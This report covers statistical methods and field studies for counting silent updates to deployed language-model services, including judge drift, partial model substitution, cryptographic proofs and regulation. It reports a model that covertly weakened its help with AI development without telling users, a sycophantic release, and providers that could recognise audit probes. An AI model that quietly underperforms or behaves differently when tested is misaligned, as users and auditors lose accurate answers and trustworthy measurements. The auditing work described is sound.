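For comparison, a common method that repeats a 5% test on a rolling window gave false alarms in 75% of unchanged assistant-answer streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams.

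The system monitor detects only falling scores, and the replacement judge was slightly more lenient, so the monitor could hardly have attributed that change to the system. The stricter prompt is therefore the better test. The number of anchors also matters. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs with assistant answers in which only the judge had changed. In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the system had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too. An auditor who used these verdicts to count updates would miss any that coincided with a change of judge.

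An auditor who stored the original outputs can instead rescore the entire log with one fixed judge. An open model on the auditor's own hardware would work, since no provider can replace it. Suzuki's Gemma model returned byte-identical assessments in all 700 runs over two days, but outputs changed with the type of graphics processor and the serving software's scheduling settings, so the auditor has to keep those fixed too.

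## Does each change in outputs correspond to one update?

Suppose the log still contains three changes after the auditor has allowed for correlated noise, seasonal traffic and unreliable judges, but the provider lists only two updates. Accusing the provider of hiding a third would be premature, because one update can produce several change-points, and several updates can produce one or none. In many documented incidents, the outputs changed even though the model's weights did not.

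### What outputs reveal about the cause

New weights can alter any answer. Quantisation stores the same weights at lower precision and usually shifts the token probabilities slightly. A system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation, can change the tone, length or subject of replies. Safety filters affect only the requests or replies they flag. A new tokeniser divides text differently and normally comes with new weights, because a model learns its weights for one tokeniser. Inference software controls how the server does the arithmetic and picks each token, and the hardware affects the rounding.

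Several of these causes can have the same effect. If a model starts refusing a kind of request, the provider may have changed the filter, the system prompt or the weights. A small shift in log probabilities could come from quantisation or a different type of processor. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, conclude that testing outputs alone cannot determine whether a discrepancy comes from another model, a search tool or some other part of the serving system. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate the causes, since any lasting difference can matter to users.

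Some evidence narrows the possible causes. If a model starts answering questions about recent events correctly, quantisation cannot be the reason, although a search tool could be. If the input token count that an endpoint reports for a fixed probe rises from 12 to 15, the provider has changed the tokeniser, the hidden text around the probe or the way it counts tokens.

Outputs can also change for reasons other than training. In August 2025, some Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to misconfigured servers, though an auditor might have suspected a bad round of training. Two products can behave very differently even with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two share their weights, but Fable 5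 sends cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and so performs much like that model on cybersecurity tests.

All of these modifications are silent updates if the provider does not disclose them. An auditor who wants to count only new weights needs information from the provider.

### One release, several change-points

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a release and its reversal appear in a log. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

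An ideal log would have enough measurements at every moment to reveal any difference in the replies it covers. If each step had taken effect instantly, such a log would have three change-points, one each for the release, the new system prompt and the rollback. An auditor who knew only about the release and the rollback would expect two.

The release and the rollback were gradual, however. If a share $\pi_t$ of requests goes to the new version at time $t$, the distribution of the replies is

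$$P_t = (1-\pi_t)\,P_{\text{old}} + \pi_t\,P_{\text{new}},$$

and it changes whenever $\pi_t$ does. A provider that moves 1%, then 10%, then 50% and finally all of its traffic to a new version creates four change-points with one release. A steady increase creates a slope, which a step model divides into a number of steps that depends on the noise. In a log of daily averages for GPT-4o, Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday would each have had their own mixture of versions. That could produce six change-points, even ignoring the last hours of Sunday.

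An auditor's observations also depend on how the provider divides traffic. If it assigns versions by account, an auditor with one account sees a single clean switch, but another auditor may see it on a different date. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, so anyone in that group could have logged the change before 24 April.

The release also combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately, then merges them into one model. These adjustments reach users together, so they produce one change-point. In its early assessment, OpenAI suspected that changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model flatter users, and an outside auditor has even less chance of separating their effects.

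### Faults that affect a fraction of requests

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 began with an error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One produced the stray characters, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely token.

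The table gives the change-points that an ideal log would contain for several endpoints, treating each fault and each repair as a single step.

| Endpoint | Dates of change | Change-points |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Anthropic's API | 5, 25 and 29 August; 2 and 4 September | 5 |
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's API | 25 and 28 August | 2 each |
| Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's API | 25 or 26 August; 4 September | 2 |
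| Sonnet 4, Google Cloud's Vertex AI | 27 August; 16 September | 2 |

Five is a minimum for Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API because the misrouted share varied from hour to hour, the routing repair was not complete until 16 September, and the token-dropping fault may also have affected the model, although Anthropic could not reproduce it there. None of the changes involved new weights, so a provider could truthfully say that the model stayed the same, and a lower bound of five on $K$ would still be correct.

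An auditor would probably have missed most of these changes in a real log. Suppose the auditor sends 100 questions a day and 90% of the answers normally follow the requested format. Misrouting 0.8% of answers would have lowered that rate by only 0.7 points, even if every misrouted answer had failed. The detectability floor is about 2.7 points for comparing the twenty days before 5 August with the twenty days after, even when the auditor knows the date. If the 16% peak had lasted a whole day and every misrouted answer had failed, the rate would have dropped by 14 points, just above the one-day floor of 12. But the peak lasted an hour, and many misrouted answers were presumably fine.

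On Vertex AI, the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. An auditor sending 100 requests a day would expect to encounter it less than once in almost seven years. The definition of $K$ includes the two change-points in the table, but they are far too small for this auditor to detect.

Misrouting also violated the independence that most counting methods assume. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, its follow-up messages were likely to go there too. An auditor who asked all 100 questions in one conversation might have had nearly all of them misrouted, or none of them. The day's score would then contain little more information about the routing than the answer to a single question.

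### Changes that most probes would miss

xAI had three incidents in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes the May incident and mentions one from February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI blamed both on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI dated the later one to the early hours of 14 May.

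In July, the cause was a software update that inserted outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. A daily probe at noon would have recorded the faulty version once, while one at 6 p.m. would have missed it and shown only a missing reading on 8 July.

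If xAI ended each incident in one step, an ideal log of the bot would have six change-points for the year, three for the faulty changes and three for the repairs. A log of xAI's developer API would probably have none of these, because the instructions belonged to the bot on X. Even on X, an auditor would miss the February change if their probes never led Grok to use the affected sources.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in enough detail to work out how much the count depends on the probes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed this. On 26 March, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the feature keep clearing reasoning on every later turn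 until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew on 20 April.

The table shows what four auditors would find in ideal logs of the same model, Opus 4.6, if their copies of the tool updated immediately.

| How the auditor collects the log | Dates of change | Change-points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default reasoning, resuming idle sessions | 4 and 26 March; 7, 10, 16 and 20 April | 6 |
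| Claude Code, default reasoning, new session each day | 4 March; 7, 16 and 20 April | 4 |
| Claude Code, fixed reasoning level, new session each day | 16 and 20 April | 2 |
| Direct requests to the API | None | 0 |

Each of the four counts is correct for its own log. The first matches the three changes and three reversals, but it does not equal the number of silent updates, because Anthropic had explained the new reasoning level to users in a dialog box. The instruction on length shipped the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so an auditor whose log switched to the newest model that day would have recorded both as one change-point.

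Whether an auditor detects an update also depends on what it measures. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the instruction on length lowered quality by 3%. With 100 questions a day and a 90% baseline, the smallest change the auditor could reliably detect by comparing four days with the previous four is about 6 points, so its quality score would probably have missed the drop. Reply length might have revealed the instruction easily, since it limited most final answers to 100 words.

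Claude Fable 5 had a restriction that was even harder to observe. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card of 9 June 2026, which described safeguards that would make the model less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After researchers protested, the company promised to make the safeguards visible, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the next day.

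Fable 5 had the restriction from its release, so a log of its outputs could not contain a change-point for when the restriction was introduced. Replacing the restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model would create a change-point, but only in replies to flagged requests. An auditor who sampled 100 ordinary requests a day would expect to collect 0.06 flagged requests in the first two days. Even an auditor who asked about AI development could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's normal ability, because there were no earlier, unrestricted answers to compare it with.

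### Sending some requests to another model

Providers also route requests between models on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. In a February forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user described the tool slowing down during the afternoon, and the user's technical log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. A record of that account's outputs could contain a change-point on a day when OpenAI updated neither model.

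A dishonest host can save money by using the same technique to answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The mixture formula for gradual releases also applies here, with the substitute as the new version and a share $\pi$ that may stay small indefinitely. Every change in $\pi$ is a change-point. If the host uses the substitute only at busy times, $\pi$ rises and falls repeatedly, so $K$ can be large even though the host set up the rule once.

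Routing a small share of requests to a substitute model is hard to detect because it barely changes the average output. If the real model follows the requested format 90% of the time and the substitute 70%, routing 10% of requests to the substitute lowers the average by only 2 percentage points. Detecting a share $\pi$ through an average takes about $1/\pi^2$ times as many requests as detecting a complete replacement. With 100 questions a day and a known start date, the auditor needs about six days of data both before and after that date to detect a share of 25%, five weeks for 10%, and nearly five months for 5%.

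Miao and colleagues estimate the share with questions that have a few possible answers, such as a request to pick a number. Different models favour different numbers. Suppose the real model picks 7 in 60% of replies and the substitute in 20%. If the endpoint picks 7 in 56%, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.60-0.56}{0.60-0.20} = 0.10.$$

The method combines several questions and finds the substitute and the share that best explain all the answers. Using several questions helps because a change in temperature might also reduce the 7s to 56%, but would be unlikely to change the answers to every question in the same proportions as a substitute would.

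An audit with five questions and 250 requests costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detected most complete replacements among 16 models, but 250 requests give only a rough estimate of a small share. In the example above, the standard error of $\hat\pi$ would be about 8 percentage points if all 250 requests asked for a number. An auditor making one such estimate a week could not reliably tell from two consecutive weeks whether the share had risen from 10% to 20%. The estimate also assumes that the share is the same for all requests and the auditor has a trusted source for each candidate model. Miao and colleagues found that small configuration changes could also trigger the test even when the model was the same.

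*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate model substitution from configuration changes, but it requires the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates how surprising each reply is compared with what the model would normally write. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that are very surprising. The method first adjusts a single temperature so that the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the endpoint if there are more than a range of honest configurations would produce.

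None of the 26 honest endpoints had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The next table gives the probability of detecting partial substitution with 200 requests at the hosts' default settings when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
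| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Model from a different family | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows involve the same older model on different platforms. Its replies from the developer's platform were nearly indistinguishable from those of the advertised model, and doubling the number of requests did not help at a 10% share. The detectability floor for substitution therefore depends on both the substitute model and how the provider serves it. Two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues' model equality testing, had no power at a 10% share with short replies when calibrated to accept the same honest configurations.

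For an open model, the auditor could track both a general distance between replies and the number of very surprising replies over time. A change in only the distance would suggest a new configuration, while a change in both would suggest a different model. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the API-TAIL experiments could not cover every possible configuration.

A provider that can recognise probes could mislead any of these methods. Miao and colleagues point out that the share of substituted replies in audited traffic can then differ from the share that ordinary users receive. A confidence set might therefore have its stated coverage for changes in the replies to probes but be wrong about changes in the replies to ordinary users.

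### Records that could supply the true count

Public changelogs are the easiest record to obtain, but they contain only what a provider chooses to publish. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 now has an entry dated 11 June 2026 recording that the hidden safeguards were replaced. The card no longer contains the safeguards' original description, but Willison's excerpt preserves it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. The published prompts might not have revealed the July fault, in which separate software inserted the outdated instructions.

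Status pages record when a provider noticed a problem, which can be long after it began. Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) on 12 September that it had found the root causes of its faults, 38 days after the first one began. Many notices give no cause. When OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it said only that it was investigating. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about 11 hours of intermittently malformed replies in August. An ideal log would show the start and end of that episode as two change-points, but readers cannot tell from the notice whether a new release caused it.

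Copies of status pages can add errors. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) lists the incident as starting and ending in the same minute on 17 May, but the updates on the same page begin on 15 May. An auditor who used the listed start time to check a log would look for the change two days late.

Identifiers returned with each reply are more precise. The model name in the GPT-5.3-Codex user's log showed the rerouting directly. But identifiers can change far more often than behaviour does, as with the 37 configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from one pinned GPT-4o version. The provider also controls what the identifier contains, so relying on a matching identifier means trusting the provider.

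Internal release records would be much better evidence than outputs for counting updates. The published accounts of the GPT-4o, Grok and Claude incidents give dates, and sometimes hours, that outsiders could not have obtained from outputs. A regulator with access to the full records could count every deployment, including those with no visible effect. It would still have to decide whether a rollback counts as an update and whether a release in four stages counts once or four times. Records also do not automatically explain behaviour. Anthropic knew about its load-balancing change of 29 August and about the rise in complaints that day, but did not immediately connect them.

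### Proving which model answered

Technical proofs could reduce the need to trust a provider's records. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider attaches a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to each reply. A verifier with the same weights repeats the calculations and compares the results, allowing for small differences between processors. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking a reply is faster than generating it because the verifier can process all the reply's tokens at once. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the weights to a trusted auditor.

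Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and can then prove that a reply came from those weights. As long as the commitment stays the same, the weights have not changed. But the proofs are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Faster systems have probably appeared since, but an auditor would do better to demand proofs for a random sample of replies than for all of them.

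Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. A protected processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the statement can include a fingerprint of the weights. In a 2024 test of Nvidia's H100 processors, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. However, the hardware is vulnerable to people with physical access. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone who connects inexpensive equipment to a server's memory can extract the keys that sign such statements. This matters because an AI provider often owns or controls the servers that the auditor wants to check.

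All three methods need the provider's cooperation. A proof about the weights does not reveal a new system prompt or a new safety filter outside the model unless the provider includes those in the proof. It also covers only the replies that come with it, so a provider could still answer other requests with a different model. Requiring a proof with every reply would prevent this, but currently only TOPLOC and trusted hardware keep the overhead low.

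### What the law requires providers to record

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it to regulators on request. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the accompanying code of practice also agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Regulators could use these records to identify a model's documented versions, but the public has no right to see the records. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

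The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must log events automatically and undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for many systems. An auditor should therefore check which date applies before treating a missing log as a violation.

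California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring public notice of updates. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves much of the definition of "substantially modified" to the companies, and large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to report. A small change to the system prompt would probably not qualify, even if it altered the replies to every probe.

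Whether a company has complied with the law can depend on how it worded its own safety framework, as an early dispute shows. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". An auditor who found an unreported change could face a similar argument about whether the change was substantial.

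The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most specific system, but it covers only medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application but has to document them. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new application. An inspector could compare the change-points in a device's log with the manufacturer's dated records, which auditors of general AI services usually cannot do. But a manufacturer that builds its device on another company's API can record only the updates that the provider discloses or that its own tests detect.

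## How many changes have been counted in real services?

Providers rarely make their release records public, so the available counts come from outsiders who monitor outputs. Chauvin's research group ran the two main field studies, one tracking log probabilities and the other tracking prompts on which two or more first tokens tie for most likely.

### Log probabilities from 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints of ten providers every hour. Some endpoints joined late or dropped out, so the average tracking time was about 83 days, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for each yearly rate, using a simple model explained below. Where the count is zero, it gives a one-sided limit.

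| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes | Changes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 to 5.1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
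| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | up to 0.43 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.0 | up to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | up to 30 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.61 to 1.19 |

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes they had suspected by then. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

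Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, although anyone can download those models and users might expect them to be the most stable. The other three changes were at Azure and xAI. Those two companies and OpenAI together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint-year, compared with 1.08 for the remaining providers. The overall rate of 0.86 therefore depends heavily on which providers the study included, and Chutes alone supplied 71 of the 189 endpoints.

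Some of the changes may have been trivial for users. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokeniser.

### What the counting rule guarantees

The rule flags a change when the difference between two adjacent 24-hour windows is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. A flagged change would be nearly certain to be real if the differences were normally distributed, but nobody has shown that they are. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, only limits the share of values that far above the mean to 1 in 145. The study made roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so this allows up to about 2,600 false alarms. The real number is surely far smaller, but the rule doesn't put a useful limit on it.

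The rule can also miss real changes, especially rollbacks. When an update shifts the outputs, the difference between the windows climbs for 24 hours and falls for another 24. The running mean and standard deviation cover 100 hours, so for the next few days they include this bump. If the bump has height $d$, it raises the mean to about $0.24d$ and the standard deviation to about $0.32d$. A second change during that time must therefore reach

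$$0.24d + 12 \times 0.32d \approx 4d$$

to count. A rollback is about as large as the update it reverses, so the rule would record only one change if a provider withdrew an update after four days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Very short episodes are harder still to find. One that lasts six hours fills only a quarter of a window, and the difference reaches only a quarter of its full height.

### Tied tokens on 53 endpoints

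The second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days around January 2026. It recorded a change if the answers stayed close to the original reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

A public record matches one of the eight. On 29 January, Together AI's changelog listed a redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Chauvin says the company did this "silently (though with a public announcement)", but it was not a silent update in the sense used here, because the provider had disclosed it. It is the only one of the 45 changes in the two studies with direct confirmation.

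The changelog may also help explain the changes B3IT found in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the paper suggests the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. Neither has confirmed this.

Eight endpoints changed at least once, but the total number of changes may be higher. B3IT kept comparing each endpoint with its original reference, so after one lasting change, further updates would usually leave the answers just as far from that reference. The rule also needs four days on each side of a change, so in a 23-day log it can only find changes in the middle 16 days or so.

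### From counts to yearly rates

A Poisson model turns these counts into rates with intervals. It assumes that changes happen independently of one another and at a constant rate $\lambda$ per endpoint-year. The number $N$ in $T$ endpoint-years then satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(N = k) = e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{(\lambda T)^k}{k!}.$$

A count of 37 changes over 42.8 endpoint-years gives an estimated rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months. The 95% interval for this rate is 0.61 to 1.19. It contains every $\lambda$ for which a count of 37 or more and a count of 37 or fewer each have a probability of at least 2.5%, which corresponds to expected counts between 26.1 and 51.0.

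The count of zero for OpenAI still allows for occasional changes. If each endpoint changes $\lambda$ times a year on average, the probability of seeing no change in 6.9 endpoint-years is $e^{-6.9\lambda}$, which falls to 5% at $\lambda = 0.43$. The data are therefore compatible with an average of one change per endpoint every 28 months, and the rate could be higher if the rule missed some changes.

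For B3IT, 53 endpoints over 23 days make about 3.3 endpoint-years. Eight changes in that time give a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, with an interval of 1.0 to 4.7. If only the middle 16 days count as observation time, the rate rises by more than 40%, to 3.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Both intervals are wide because they are based on only eight changes.

### What the intervals leave out

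These intervals describe chance variation in the number of detected changes. They would describe the number of actual changes only if the detector found every change and never raised a false alarm. Suppose instead that it finds a share $p$ of real changes and adds $f$ false ones per endpoint-year. The detected rate is then

$$r = p\lambda + f.$$

With $r = 0.86$, the true rate is 1.7 changes a year if the detector misses half of all changes and raises no false alarms, and 0.66 if it misses none but raises 0.2 false alarms a year. Neither field study could estimate $p$ or $f$ on live endpoints, because nobody outside the companies knows when the changes happened. Monitoring more endpoints would narrow the Poisson interval but would not correct for missed changes or false alarms.

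Some detected shifts are real but are caused by a change in the date. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions from 3 to 9 December 2025. OpenAI's servers add the current date to the hidden instructions, so the full prompt differed every day even though the researchers sent the same text. Accuracy varied by up to 4% over the week. An auditor who logs benchmark scores could mistake this variation for an update.

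The assumption of independence also fails, because one action by a provider can change many endpoints at once. Two of the 37 changes in the log-probability study appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model. A new version of a host's inference software could affect every model the host serves. If all 37 changes had come in simultaneous pairs, there would be only about 18 independent events, and the interval for the rate would widen to roughly 0.5 to 1.4.

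The effect on OpenAI's count of zero changes could be much larger. Its 19 endpoints were tracked for an average of 133 days each. If every OpenAI update affected all 19 together, and the tracking periods coincided, the data would amount to observing one system for 133 days. Zero changes would then be compatible with a rate of up to about 8 a year, instead of 0.43.

Changes also cluster on particular endpoints. If all 189 endpoints had the same rate and tracking time, a Poisson model would predict about 0.2 endpoints with three or more changes. Chauvin and colleagues show at least two such endpoints, a Hermes model at Nebius and a DeepSeek model at Fireworks. The average rate is therefore a poor forecast for any one endpoint, which may change often for a while and then stay the same for months.

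B3IT's higher rate does not show that changes became more common in 2026. The first study could include only endpoints that return log probabilities, while the second needed endpoints with at least one tied prompt. The studies also covered different hosts at different times of year, and B3IT's selection contained many cheap endpoints for open models. The detectors also differ in what they respond to, since a small update can break a tie between two tokens while changing the log probabilities far too little to reach the first study's threshold of 1.0. To compare the rates, researchers would have to run both detectors on the same endpoints over the same days.

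### A monitor that publishes running totals

Another group publishes a running count for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change event and uses the latest answers as the new baseline. The results appear on a public website. According to Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting*, the site covers AI developers, large cloud companies, specialist hosts and services that route requests between them.

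In laboratory tests, the monitor recorded exactly one event for each deliberate change. It detected most changes at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The totals for live endpoints are harder to interpret. In November 2025, the monitor tracked the model Kimi K2 at several hosts. It recorded no change at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an event.

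DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model several times a day. More plausibly, requests went to machines with different hardware or settings, so each new baseline captured a different mix of machines. In that case, the number of events counted depends mostly on how often the monitor runs. Checking every four hours would produce up to 180 events a month, and checking every two hours up to 360. The paper acknowledges that such randomness makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

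In December 2025 the monitor also flagged a change at Parasail, another host, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. As with the field studies, the published totals do not include an error rate for the count.

### Repeated tests of chatbots

The studies so far used developer APIs. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, instead used ordinary chat interfaces. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 government actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day. Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

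- **Mistral.** On 27 September the provider moved the account to a new version of its chat service. Comments on government actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and stayed long for the rest of the month.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** On six days, the model gave August 2026 as the end of its training knowledge instead of the usual January. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September, both effort settings gave markedly more neutral scores. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown.

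The three changes are episodes, and they contain many more change-points. Mistral's log has one change-point. Sonnet's has four, because its unusual days were 18 to 21 and 23 to 24 September, with a normal day in between. Opus alternated between unusual and normal days, which makes six if each switch was real. The total is then eleven, counting the two Opus settings once. An auditor therefore can't directly compare the "three changes" with another study's count of change-points.

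The evidence is strongest for Mistral, because the interface changed visibly at the same time. Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking at the scores, so a test of those same days would exaggerate the evidence. The paper instead compares all days before the Opus 5.5 release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differ at the 5% level. That test shuffles the days, which assumes they are exchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other even when nothing has changed.

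Vasilyev cites a longer series by Cen and colleagues (2025), who questioned twelve models on nearly every day of the 2024 US election campaign. The answers sometimes drifted slowly and sometimes changed suddenly. Some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates, but the rest had no explanation. In another longer series, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small political drift, often at the time of new releases.

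*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-5 on only two dates, in August and October 2025, and found that its behaviour had reversed. The test used 14 conversation openings, each followed by 20 turns with a simulated user, and a language model graded the answers. A change in the grader or the simulated user could have caused the reversal, but the same procedure gave roughly the same results for ChatGPT-4o on both dates, so a change in ChatGPT-5 itself is more likely. OpenAI intended the endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, to follow the model in ChatGPT, so the result is good evidence of at least one change under that name but weak evidence that OpenAI broke any promise to keep the model fixed.

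### Gateways and hosted open models

A gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways by asking each model the same 55 questions five times, then used classifiers to predict which model had written each answer. The classifiers attributed 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

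Lin and colleagues call these results a snapshot. A gateway with a share of 35% might have mixed models in the same proportions all year or started mixing them the week before the measurement. The audit by Miao and colleagues has the same limit, since its p-value applies to one endpoint at one time.

One part of the gateway study follows behaviour over a short time, during 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o. The official API returned a single configuration code, while one gateway returned four. That implies at least three switches during the test, and possibly many more if the gateway moved back and forth between codes. As with OpenAI's own codes, a switch did not necessarily affect the answers.

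In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a longer record, with logs and continuous speed measurements from October to December 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts of open-weight models. They describe each endpoint as varying over time, but publish summaries for the whole quarter instead of dated shifts. They also do not claim that endpoints with the same model name run the same weights.

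In their results, 23 hosts provided access to each of the most widely offered DeepSeek models. In one comparison, choosing among hosts lowered the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% relative to buying directly from its developer. A customer who uses a router to find the lowest price may therefore see a change-point whenever the router switches hosts, even if no host has updated anything.

### No published confidence set for the count

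As of early December 2026, no study appears to have computed a confidence set for the number of changes in the logs of a deployed AI system. The field studies report point estimates, and their detection thresholds do not limit overcounting or undercounting across a whole log.

A simple lower bound would be easy to add in some cases. In Vasilyev's Mistral log, comments were longer on every one of the 16 days after the switch than on any of the 14 days before it. If nothing had changed and the days were exchangeable, the probability of such a perfect separation at that date, in either direction, would be

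$$\frac{2}{\binom{30}{14}} \approx \frac{1}{73\text{ million}}.$$

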